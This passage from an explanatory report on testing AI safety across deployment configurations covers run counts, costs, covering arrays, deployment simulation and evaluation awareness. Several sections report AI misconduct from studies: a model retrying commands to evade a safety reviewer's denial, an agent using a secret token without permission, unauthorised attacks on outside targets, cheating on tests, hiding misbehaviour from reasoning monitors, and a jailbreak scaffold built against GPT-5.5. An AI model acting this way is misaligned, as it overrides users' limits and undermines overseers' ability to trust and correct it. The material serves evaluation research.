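Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure in each configuration to put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1 percent. That is 63,000 runs for the array and 1,836,000 for the full set. If one run fails, that configuration needs about 4,700 runs instead.

Repeats are also worth less than new items. A model that handles a request safely once will probably do so again, so five answers to one request contain less information than answers to five different requests. If ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same item and m is the number of repeats, then n runs are worth about

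n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 runs count as only 333. Testers who want a low upper bound should write more items and repeat each one less. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. A failure rate of 0.1 percent on 3,000 requests for help with crimes doesn't imply the same rate for all of a product's traffic.

Comparing configurations also takes many runs. Testers need about 1,140 independent runs of each configuration to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2 and 4 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Covering arrays help because testers can combine rows. Memory with errors appears in five rows of the array above, so testers can estimate its average effect from 5,000 runs. But this average may hide a large effect in one product.

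### Money and time

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose a chat test sends 3,000 tokens, mostly the system prompt and tool descriptions, and the model writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The run costs 2.4 cents for input and 4 cents for output, or 6.4 cents. The same run would cost 1.6 cents on GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI lists at $2 and $10.

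Agent tasks cost more because the scaffold resends the growing conversation to the model at every step. Suppose a task takes 50 calls with an average input of 40,000 tokens, and the model writes 30,000 tokens in total. The 2 million input tokens would cost $16 at Fable 5.2's full price. But most of that input repeats text the model has already received, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reread stored text. If 95 percent of the input is repeated, the task costs about $2.40 including output, ignoring any surcharge for storing the text. Without storage, it costs about $17.

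Published figures cover a similar range. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost $40,000, or about $1.84 each. For a test of long office tasks, the software vendor Arize estimates that Fable 5 costs about $1,000 per fully correct result and succeeds 3 percent of the time, which implies roughly $30 per attempt.

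| Test plan | Runs | Chat test at $0.064 | Agent task at $2.40 | Long agent task at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 configurations, 1,000 runs each | 21,000 | $1,300 | $50,000 | $630,000 |
| 612 configurations, 1,000 runs each | 612,000 | $39,000 | $1.5 million | $18 million |
| 21 configurations, 3,000 runs each | 63,000 | $4,000 | $150,000 | $1.9 million |
| 612 configurations, 3,000 runs each | 1,836,000 | $118,000 | $4.4 million | $55 million |

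A large developer could therefore afford to run short chat tests on every configuration in this example. Covering arrays matter much more for agent tasks, for outside researchers with small budgets, and for tests that must be repeated often. Running the $39,000 chat test weekly would cost about $2 million a year, compared with $70,000 for the array.

Anthropic charges half price for batch processing of its 5.1 models, which can lower these figures. Batching suits single messages better than conversations, where each turn has to wait for the one before. The table leaves out the cost of the judge model. If GPT-6 Sol reads 1,500 tokens and writes 200 to score each chat answer, scoring adds half a cent per run.

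Testing time depends mostly on how many runs testers can do at once. If a chat run takes 20 seconds and testers do 50 at a time, the array takes a little over two hours and the full set nearly three days. If each run is instead a half-hour agent task, the array takes about nine days and the full set about 255. Testers who have to use a chat product's own website will need longer, because the number of messages an account can send is limited.

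Review time also grows with the number of configurations. If reviewers spend two minutes on each of 50 answers per configuration, the array takes 35 hours and the full set takes 1,020 hours, or about six months of one person's work. For short chat tests, paying reviewers could easily cost more than running the model. Building the tests takes work too (eight person-months for JHipster), and every new kind of tool needs its own sandbox.

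### Where the method breaks

#### Random failures

A covering array includes every pair of settings in at least one test. In most ordinary software, one test is enough to reveal a fault caused by a pair, but a model may fail only occasionally under the same conditions. If a pair causes failures in 0.5 percent of runs, 200 independent runs have only a 63 percent chance of showing at least one failure, since 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Testers would need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance.

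Chance can also produce false alarms. If testers compare each of the 612 configurations with a standard one at the 5 percent significance level, they should expect about 31 to look different even if all are equally safe. With 21 configurations, they should expect about one. A larger matrix therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second round of tests on any configuration that looks different.

#### Prompts and histories are not short lists

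The array includes only one "typical operator" prompt, which the testers wrote, but a developer may have thousands of operators. A paragraph of different instructions can change the result greatly, as it did for GPT-5.2's tool use in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. Memory has the same problem, because the three values in the table stand for an unlimited number of possible histories.

Testers can break a prompt into parts and treat each part as a factor. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) divides Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks, 22 of which can be removed without breaking the product's tools or security rules. Keeping or removing each of these 22 gives about 4.2 million versions of the prompt. Mason tested how well models followed the instructions when he removed one block at a time, then when he removed pairs using two-way covering arrays.

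Removing any block from the English prompt made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow the instructions less well overall, but removing most blocks from a Spanish translation made it follow them better. The instruction against giving time estimates had the largest effect in English. Removing it lowered the average score there by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score in Spanish by 0.08. A developer who tests only the English prompt could therefore misjudge which instructions are useful in Spanish.

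Mason's experiments took 19,118 calls and cost $68.95 in total, so tests of this kind can be cheap. But he ran each test question only three times per condition, and for some questions the model graded its own answers. When he removed pairs of blocks in Spanish, the average change was only 0.01, which is weak evidence that the instructions generally interfere with one another. The experiments measured obedience to a coding product's instructions, not safety.

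#### One failure, several possible causes

A small array can show that a configuration fails without showing why. Suppose only row 8 of the example fails. In that row, a coding agent has email, a memory with errors, standard filters and low reasoning. Ten of the row's 15 pairs of settings also appear in rows that passed. The other five appear nowhere else, so the cause could be email combined with the faulty memory, the coding prompt combined with email, or any of the three other pairs. It could also be a combination of three or more settings. To find out, testers have to change one setting at a time in new runs.

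The array also can't separate the effect of age from the effect of filters in the consumer app. Its only adult row for that app has filters off, while all of its under-18 rows have them on. If adults received more harmful answers, either difference could explain it. Adding an adult row with standard filters would help separate the two effects.

Stöckle and colleagues encountered this problem with the Windows settings. They trained a decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes/no questions, to identify which settings had broken a function. In simulations with known causes, it did worse than they had expected on two-way and three-way arrays, mainly because the arrays had too few rows to learn from. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) covers locating arrays, which mathematicians designed to identify the settings that cause a failure.

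Even testing every combination of components may not provide enough data to estimate all their interactions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional components in an AI agent that answered factual questions. The agent scored 0.284 with one of the components alone and 0.210 with all five, so adding components could make it worse. But a statistical model with a term for each pair of components had to estimate 16 parameters from only 32 results. It fitted random variation as well as real effects, and a simpler model without the pair terms did better on a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters. To estimate interactions in safety tests, where scaffolds have helped some models and hurt others, testers would need results for individual test items as well as the average for each configuration.

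### Covering arrays on AI models

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) directly compared covering arrays with other ways of choosing tests. Wan and Wang gave four small vision-language models 1,500 questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which made 400 combinations of image and question changes. They ran all 400, so they knew which failures a smaller test would miss.

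They first selected questions that a model answered correctly both in the original form and after each change was made on its own. For the two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6 percent of the tests that combined changes to these questions failed, but 26 to 29 percent of the questions failed in at least one combination. An average failure rate would make the models look much more reliable on those questions than they were.

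The table shows the percentage of these vulnerable questions that each method found with 25 tests per question.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 43 | 44 |
| Two-way covering array (average of 64) | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80 | 80 |

The covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than simply testing the strongest changes, which even the best of the 64 arrays did not beat. An array's guarantee depends on how the testers define the factors. Wan and Wang used four factors, the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the question change. A two-way array covers every pair of values from different factors, but it can miss a failure that requires a particular blur at one strength together with a particular typing error at another, because that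 failure involves all four factors. If they had treated each combination of type and strength as a single value, leaving one factor for images and one for questions, covering all pairs would have required all 400 tests.

These failures were also unusually repeatable. The models always chose their most likely next word, and about 90 percent of the Qwen failures happened again when Wan and Wang reran them. A chat product with more random output would need more runs per combination. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the failures were wrong answers, so the percentages may not carry over to safety tests of frontier models.

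Testers can also try to predict results for the combinations they don't run. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tested image and text classifiers with one or two changes at a time, then trained a second model to predict accuracy with three or four. If changes act independently, the prediction is the product of the accuracies under each change. A classifier that is right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time under three separate changes should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 percent of the time under all three. The second model is needed because many changes do not act independently.

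This approach used 60 to 80 percent fewer runs, with an overall error below 7 percent. That is accurate enough to find a configuration where a product performs very badly, but not to show that a rare, serious failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs. A developer who needs that assurance still has to test the configuration directly.

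## Choosing which configurations to test

A covering array gives every pair of settings equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. Developers can use what they know about their products to choose more selectively. They can rank configurations by expected harm, test the least protected one, choose one that matches the claim they want to make, or retest whatever has changed. They can also sample from real conversations instead of working from a list of configurations.

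### Ranking by expected harm

The expected harm from a configuration over a month is

expected harm = conversations × failure rate × severity of a failure

Suppose a consumer chat app handles 100 million conversations a month and fails once in a million, while the pharmacy's assistant handles 100,000 and fails once in a thousand. Each product then fails 100 times a month, so the number of failures gives no reason to test one before the other. If the chat app's failures are rude replies and the pharmacy's are wrong doses, the pharmacy's assistant comes first because its failures are more severe.

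The pharmacy's failures are also far cheaper to find. Testers need about 3,000 independent runs of the pharmacy's assistant to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 3 million runs of the chat app. At 6.4 cents a run, that costs about $192 for the pharmacy's assistant and $192,000 for the chat app.

In practice, testers don't know the failure rates in advance, so they also have to consider uncertainty. If they run each product 3,000 times and see no failures, the upper bound on both rates is about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the pharmacy could still have up to 100 failures a month and the chat app up to 100,000, which is a reason to keep testing the chat app. Testers should next run the configuration whose result is most likely to change a decision. Repairing a configuration already known to be faulty is more useful than testing it again.

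Ranking configurations by expected harm bases the testing budget on how people are affected, but it depends on a severity score that is mostly a matter of judgment. Two reasonable people could disagree a hundredfold about how many rude replies equal one wrong dose. The total also doesn't show how the risk is distributed among users. In this example, a pharmacy customer is a thousand times as likely as a chat user to encounter a failure in any one conversation.

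Past use is also a poor guide to where deliberate misuse will occur. People who want harmful help look for the weakest protection, so a rarely used API configuration could attract most of the abuse once someone publishes a way to exploit it.

### Testing the least protected configuration

Testers worried about misuse can start with the configuration an attacker would pick. If a model with no filters and a permissive prompt can't build a working exploit, adding filters won't enable it to. The unprotected model's result is then an upper limit for every other configuration, so testers can run one test instead of hundreds.

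That holds only if testers also give the model the best tools, scaffold and budget available on any surface. A bare model has the fewest protections, but without tools it may be far less capable than other configurations. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), UK AISI improved results on simulated network attacks by up to 59 percent when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

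OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many safety results from tests run without production safeguards, which check whether the model's own behavior is good enough. This is sensible because filters can fail. But instructions, tools and reviewers also change what a model does, and adding any of them doesn't always make the product safer.

One of OpenAI's tests shows how much the benefit can vary between models. Models did office tasks in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with and without a confirmation policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. Astra's rate of leaking data rose slightly with the policy, from 4.3 to 4.5 percent. That increase could easily be chance, but larger reversals happen. For example, the same scaffold made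 Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so.

Some failures can occur only when a protection is present, so testers cannot measure them with it turned off. Codex's Auto-review feature, for example, uses a second model to block commands that model considers unsafe. OpenAI started a set of tasks just after Auto-review had denied a request. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the denial in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did.

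The inference also fails for needless refusals, because the least protected configuration will usually refuse least. A low rate of needless refusals there is no evidence that customers of the stricter products can get legitimate help.

### Matching the configuration to the claim

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends deciding what a test should show and then choosing the set-up to fit.

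| Claim | Configuration to test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a task | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools, scaffold and budget a capable user would have | The set-up, effort and cost, and why they are a fair stand-in for real use |
| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of them | The shared conditions and their known limits |
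| The safeguards withstand attack | The safeguards in question, facing the strongest credible attack from the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and the budget |

A configuration that supports one claim may not support another. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold used compaction, a method of preserving the important context as a task grows. A scaffold without compaction could support a fair comparison between GPT-5.5 and other models, but it would understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

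When testing safeguards, the attacker's software matters as well as the prompts. When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that inserted the jailbreak into the conversation and kept it in place across turns and blocks. A tester who only typed prompts by hand could support only a narrower claim about less determined attackers.

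OpenAI also asks evaluators to check whether a score is misleading. A model might exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse the task, already know the answer, face an unsolvable task, or underperform on purpose. An initial result for GPT-5.4 from METR, an independent evaluator, implied that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Excluding successes that exploited the tests lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

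Choosing the configuration this way stops people from using a bare model's score as evidence about a chat app. But the playbook leaves open, in a footnote, how outsiders should test what a model tends to do, and testing this is a main purpose of a deployment-configured suite. The natural configuration for testing a claim about what users experience is the product they use, but an API model may have thousands of such products, and the claim alone doesn't determine which to test.

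A developer can also choose a claim that is easy to support. For example, the claim that its filters stop beginners may be true and worth knowing, but it is a poor reason to release a model that experts will attack.

### Retesting after a change

Even a well-chosen test describes a product only as it was that day. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, proposes testing again on three occasions:

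- **A more capable model:** a model beats the previous best results on general benchmarks, during training or after release.
- **A changed system:** the developer adds tools such as web search, fine-tunes the model for a particular field, lets it take in longer inputs, or gives customers a way to fine-tune it.
- **An outside advance:** someone releases a better agent framework or discovers a new way around safeguards.

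Developers can easily miss an outside advance, because nothing in their own product has changed.

To keep the work manageable, the institute uses three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying or surprising, testers spend another week or two testing by hand. In the most serious cases, experts spend several weeks attacking the model, and the institute sometimes also studies how much the model helps human participants. The institute doesn't yet know how often the quick tests miss problems that the slower ones would find.

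Retesting when a product changes saves money because the change narrows down which configurations to test. If only the email tool is new, testers can begin with the configurations that include it.

But somebody has to decide which changes require retesting. The institute's examples don't include an edited system prompt, although a few lines of instructions were enough to make Grok misbehave, if xAI's account is right. A product that changes every week will also change again before a two-week assessment ends. A practical compromise is to run a short automatic test at every change and the full suite on a fixed schedule.

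Developers' recent commitments mostly concern new models and incidents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model, and regression tests that check whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds still work. OpenAI also paused internal deployment of another model, built for long tasks, after incidents with it, and turned the observed failures into new tests. The company recommends that such tests match the length of real tasks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is part of a recurring series that reassesses threats such as misalignment.

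OpenAI also updates its system card when it builds a new product on an existing model. Twenty-six days after publishing the Astra card, on September 29, it added an appendix on "dots," always-on agents that run on Astra. Editing an existing product's system prompt would not trigger any of these OpenAI measures.

### Sampling from real use

A developer can also take real conversations and see how a new model would have continued them. Popular kinds of use then appear often in the test without anyone having to rank them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces this method, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full procedure:

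1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the product's as possible.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Count the known kinds, and use the counts to predict their rates after release.
5. After release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15.

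For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. It was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate had changed substantially. The method is therefore most useful for detecting changes.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. So even inside OpenAI,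 reproducing the product's configuration was a bigger problem than predicting what users would ask.

#### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on what a tool returns. For Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex. Each task included at least one tool call and had a conversation and workspace that OpenAI could restore. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn, using Codex's production scaffold and system prompt. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed workspace.

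A monitor then rated the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135 percent of tasks), and Astra received 34 (0.063 percent), a drop of 53 percent. If the flags are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is about 30 to 69 percent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

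In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission to use the token.

The improvement is smaller than in OpenAI's hand-built hacking test, where Sol often attacked systems outside its assignment and Astra never did. The simulation is a better guide to ordinary coding work, where both models rarely did anything this serious.

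Part of the drop could still be an artifact of the monitoring, because the monitor reads the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to reveal misbehavior in it. But many level 3 actions, such as deleting data, are visible in the tool calls.

The simulated tools weren't perfectly realistic either. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated Astra run 42.6 percent of the time. A rate of 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. In earlier work on coding agents, OpenAI had raised this rate from 11.6 to 49.5 percent by giving the simulator more information, including the original run, the code repository and past tool results.

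Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness increased the drop slightly, to 57 percent. OpenAI treats the exercise mainly as evidence about its internal use of Codex, since outside customers use the product differently.

#### What real traffic leaves out

Privacy limits which conversations a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Enterprise, the API and Codex. Their accuracy figures therefore don't cover API products, where configurations vary most.

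Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent traffic. In a companion post, OpenAI calls the results "surprisingly accurate." This is encouraging for tests of general chat, but public chats can't recreate the pharmacy's prompt, tools and customer records.

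A new product has no past conversations to sample, so its developers have to write their own test items until people start using it. When OpenAI launched dots, it could have borrowed tasks from Codex, but people may ask quite different things of an agent that is always on.

Replaying ordinary traffic also misses rare harms. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a chat app fails once in a million conversations, as in the example above, its failure rate is probably below this limit, even though it fails 100 times a month. In the Codex simulation, neither model received a level 4 flag, but 54,218 runs without one are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000. Testers still need hand-written items and deliberate attacks to look for rare, severe failures.

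### Models that recognize tests

Models often identify hand-written tests as tests. GPT-5.2 classified almost all items from traditional benchmarks as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real traffic and 5.1 percent of simulated traffic. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model at maximum reasoning effort.

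A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when watched. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test may, for example, treat a restriction as a puzzle to solve.

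Newer models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 could look much more honest in tests it recognizes than it is in use.

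Anthropic's audits found signs in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

Harmful behavior can also be hard to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The Astra system card describes simulated hacking challenges in which Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. UK AISI, which designed the test, doesn't yet know whether Astra would attack targets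 it believed were real.

Some configurations look more like tests than others, which can affect comparisons between them. A lone question to a bare model may seem more artificial than the same question with a pharmacy's prompt and a month of customer history, and this could explain part of any difference in results. Where testers can read the model's reasoning, they should record how often it mentions a test in each configuration. But this check may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the Institute's pre-release testing, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

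### Eleven rows from the example

The 612-configuration example shows how the rules work together. Suppose that most adults use the consumer app with web search and ordinary memory, that the developer has just added email to the app, and that operators' products are small and varied. A reasonable selection would be:

| Row | System prompt | Tools | Memory | Filters | Reasoning | Age | Reason for choosing it |
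|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Consumer app | Search | Ordinary | Standard | Medium | Adult | Most use |
| B | Consumer app | Search | Ordinary | Standard | Medium | Under 18 | Failures can be more severe |
| C | Consumer app | Search | Ordinary | Strict | Medium | Under 18 | Effect of stricter filters |
| D | Consumer app | Search | Errors | Standard | Medium | Adult | Effect of bad memory on the most-used product |
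| E | Consumer app | Email | Ordinary | Standard | Medium | Adult | New tool |
| F | Coding agent | Code | Ordinary | Standard | High | Adult | Heavy use, actions hard to undo |
| G | Typical operator | Search | Off | Standard | Low | Adult | High uncertainty |
| H | Typical operator | Email | Errors | Standard | Medium | Adult | False records and the power to act on them |
| I | Permissive operator | Code | Off | Off | High | Adult | Limit of what the model can do |
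| J | Permissive operator | Code | Off | Standard | High | Adult | Safeguards under attack |
| K | None | None | Off | Off | Medium | Adult | Fixed comparison with other models |

Several pairs of these rows differ in only one setting, which makes a failure easier to explain. A and B differ in age, B and C in filters, A and D in memory, A and E in tools, and I and J in filters. Comparing A, B and C separates the effects of age and filters in the consumer app, which the 21-row array couldn't do.

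The rows also need different kinds of test. For row I, testers should use a helpful-only model and the strongest scaffold available. Row J needs attackers who adapt each time they are blocked, rather than a fixed list of requests. For row G, testers could divide the runs among ten operators' prompts. Replayed conversations would suit rows A and F, which already have plenty of traffic, but not row E, where the tool is new.

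At 3,000 runs per row, testing the 11 selected rows costs about $37,000. This counts the five rows with code or email as agent tasks at $2.40 a run and the other six as chats at 6.4 cents a run. The 21-row array would cost about $74,000 at the same rates, because ten of its rows have code or email.

Testing only the eleven rows saves money, but they contain just 86 of the 159 allowed pairs of settings and leave out combinations such as the coding agent with email. The choice of rows also depends on the developer's guesses about where the danger is, whereas an array can catch a problem that nobody expected. A developer who can afford both could test the eleven rows thoroughly and run the whole array at 1,000 runs per row for about $25,000 more. Together they would still cost less than the array at 3,000 runs per row.

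The money could also pay for a wider range of tests. In Gringras's data, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in results, while the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent. This is a reason to run many kinds of test on a few configurations. Gringras still recommends testing each configuration, because individual models reacted so differently.

Testers should change the selection as results come in. If row H fails and row E passes, they can rerun H with ordinary memory to see whether the false records caused the failure. If the developer later changes the email tool, testers should repeat rows E and H first. They should repeat all eleven rows when the product gets a new model.

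## Who knows how each product is configured

To rerun any of those eleven rows, testers need to know exactly what the product contained on the day of the first test. Usually several companies each hold part of that information. Neumann and Singh argue that each party can generally see and control only the parts it manages, so typically nobody sees the whole. They also describe "cascading effects," in which one part's output becomes the next part's input and can strengthen, weaken or cancel what that part does. The person who notices a bad answer may therefore know nothing about the part that caused it.

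The developer knows which weights it trained, which tests it ran and how its own filters work. It also sees how people use its own products. OpenAI, for example, draws many of its usual evaluations from real traffic. The developer knows much less about an operator's product. A request may include a tool called "refund," but the developer can't tell whether that tool moves money or just opens a ticket for an employee.

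A cloud host runs a copy of the model on its own machines. It knows the region, its own filters and the numerical precision of its copy. Hosts sometimes store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. This is called quantization, and it can change the model's behavior.

The operator writes the system prompt, connects the tools and decides what the product remembers, but it can't see whether another company has changed the model or a filter. Users know what they typed and whether the facts in memory are true, but otherwise they mostly see the reply.

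What counts as one part also depends on who is looking. Neumann and Singh point out that a moderation service may look like a single component from outside, while its owner sees a model, several filters, review queues and custom settings. An operator who writes "moderation: on" has recorded that the service is enabled, but little about how it is configured.

### A support chatbot with four parties

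Suppose the online pharmacy moves its assistant to a cloud host and lets the assistant handle customer support, including refunds. Each party could fill in part of the configuration record.

| Party | Fields it can fill in | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model version, tests of that version, versions of its own filters | What the pharmacy's tools really do, what its software does with replies |
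| Cloud host | Copy of the model and its precision, region, versions of its own filters | How the developer trained the model, whether the pharmacy's records are correct |
| Pharmacy | System prompt, tools and permissions, memory, fallback settings, its own filters | Changes to the model or to other companies' filters |
| Customer | Her messages, the facts she corrected or deleted, what appeared on her screen | Almost everything else |

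Now suppose the host tightens its filter, which starts blocking messages that mention high doses. The pharmacy's software sends blocked messages to an older model, which is worse at following the instruction to refer dosage questions to a pharmacist. A customer asks whether she can return some double-strength tablets or should cut them in half, and the older model tells her to cut them.

The pharmacy finds that the prompt and tools haven't changed since the day before. The host finds that the filter is working as intended, and the developer finds nothing wrong with its newer model. They could find the cause by comparing records, which would show that the filter version changed just before the bad answers began.

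Agents make this harder because they may choose their tools as they work. The pharmacy can list the tools it makes available, but it has to check the log to learn which ones the agent used in a conversation.

### Matching a published test to a product

A buyer might hope to look up the safety results for the exact system she is using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, examined whether public documentation makes that possible. It covered 13 providers, seven of them developers and six of them hosts, and looked for three things:

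1. a specific version of the model that the developer tested;
2. an identifier in the API showing which version is running;
3. a clear account of which changes in behavior lead to new tests or limit earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 met the full standard, although some may have met part of it. The auditors also ran four small probes to show why the missing link matters:

- **Type of response:** a model can steer a user away from a request without refusing it, so a count of refusals misses some safety behavior.
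- **Endpoint:** DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints, the addresses where providers serve a model.
- **Language:** behavior varied with the language of the request within a single deployment.
- **Time:** behavior varied over 30 days of tests, even with settings meant to remove randomness.

The probes illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is, and the auditors could not trace the differences to particular causes. Answers can vary even when settings remove deliberate randomness. The way a provider batches requests can change them, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US and Britain.

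In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked more closely at where the link breaks. They scored nine developers and seven hosts on public documents and ordinary API access. The table gives some of the results for the developers.

| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
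| A list of which version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report naming the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to the test of that version | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main." The API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07," but the report doesn't identify which one produced the results. Matching results to chat products is even harder, because none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

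One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. A zero means outsiders can't find a link between the tests and the products, but the company may well keep one internally. Most of these developers publish serious safety tests, so the main gap is in connecting those tests to the products.

Hosts also differ in how they offer the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

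The International Network advises evaluators to run a small sample first and compare the results with published scores. This could reveal a badly degraded copy of the model, but it would probably miss a small change in safety behavior.

### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and isn't disclosed by the provider. The change can be to the model, a system prompt, a filter or a routing rule. Even a documented change can make a test out of date. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a safety score filed under that name could describe any of them.

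Outsiders can look for unannounced updates by running the same test at intervals. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 subjects. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent. OpenAI had announced no change in its policy on abortion content.

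These percentages come from very few pages, at most ten per subject. The increase for Israel therefore means no more than four additional refusals, and the increase for abortion came from two pages. Chance could also matter, because each round included every page only once. Over the whole study, GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 5.55 percent of pages, sometimes repeating the page and sometimes refusing.

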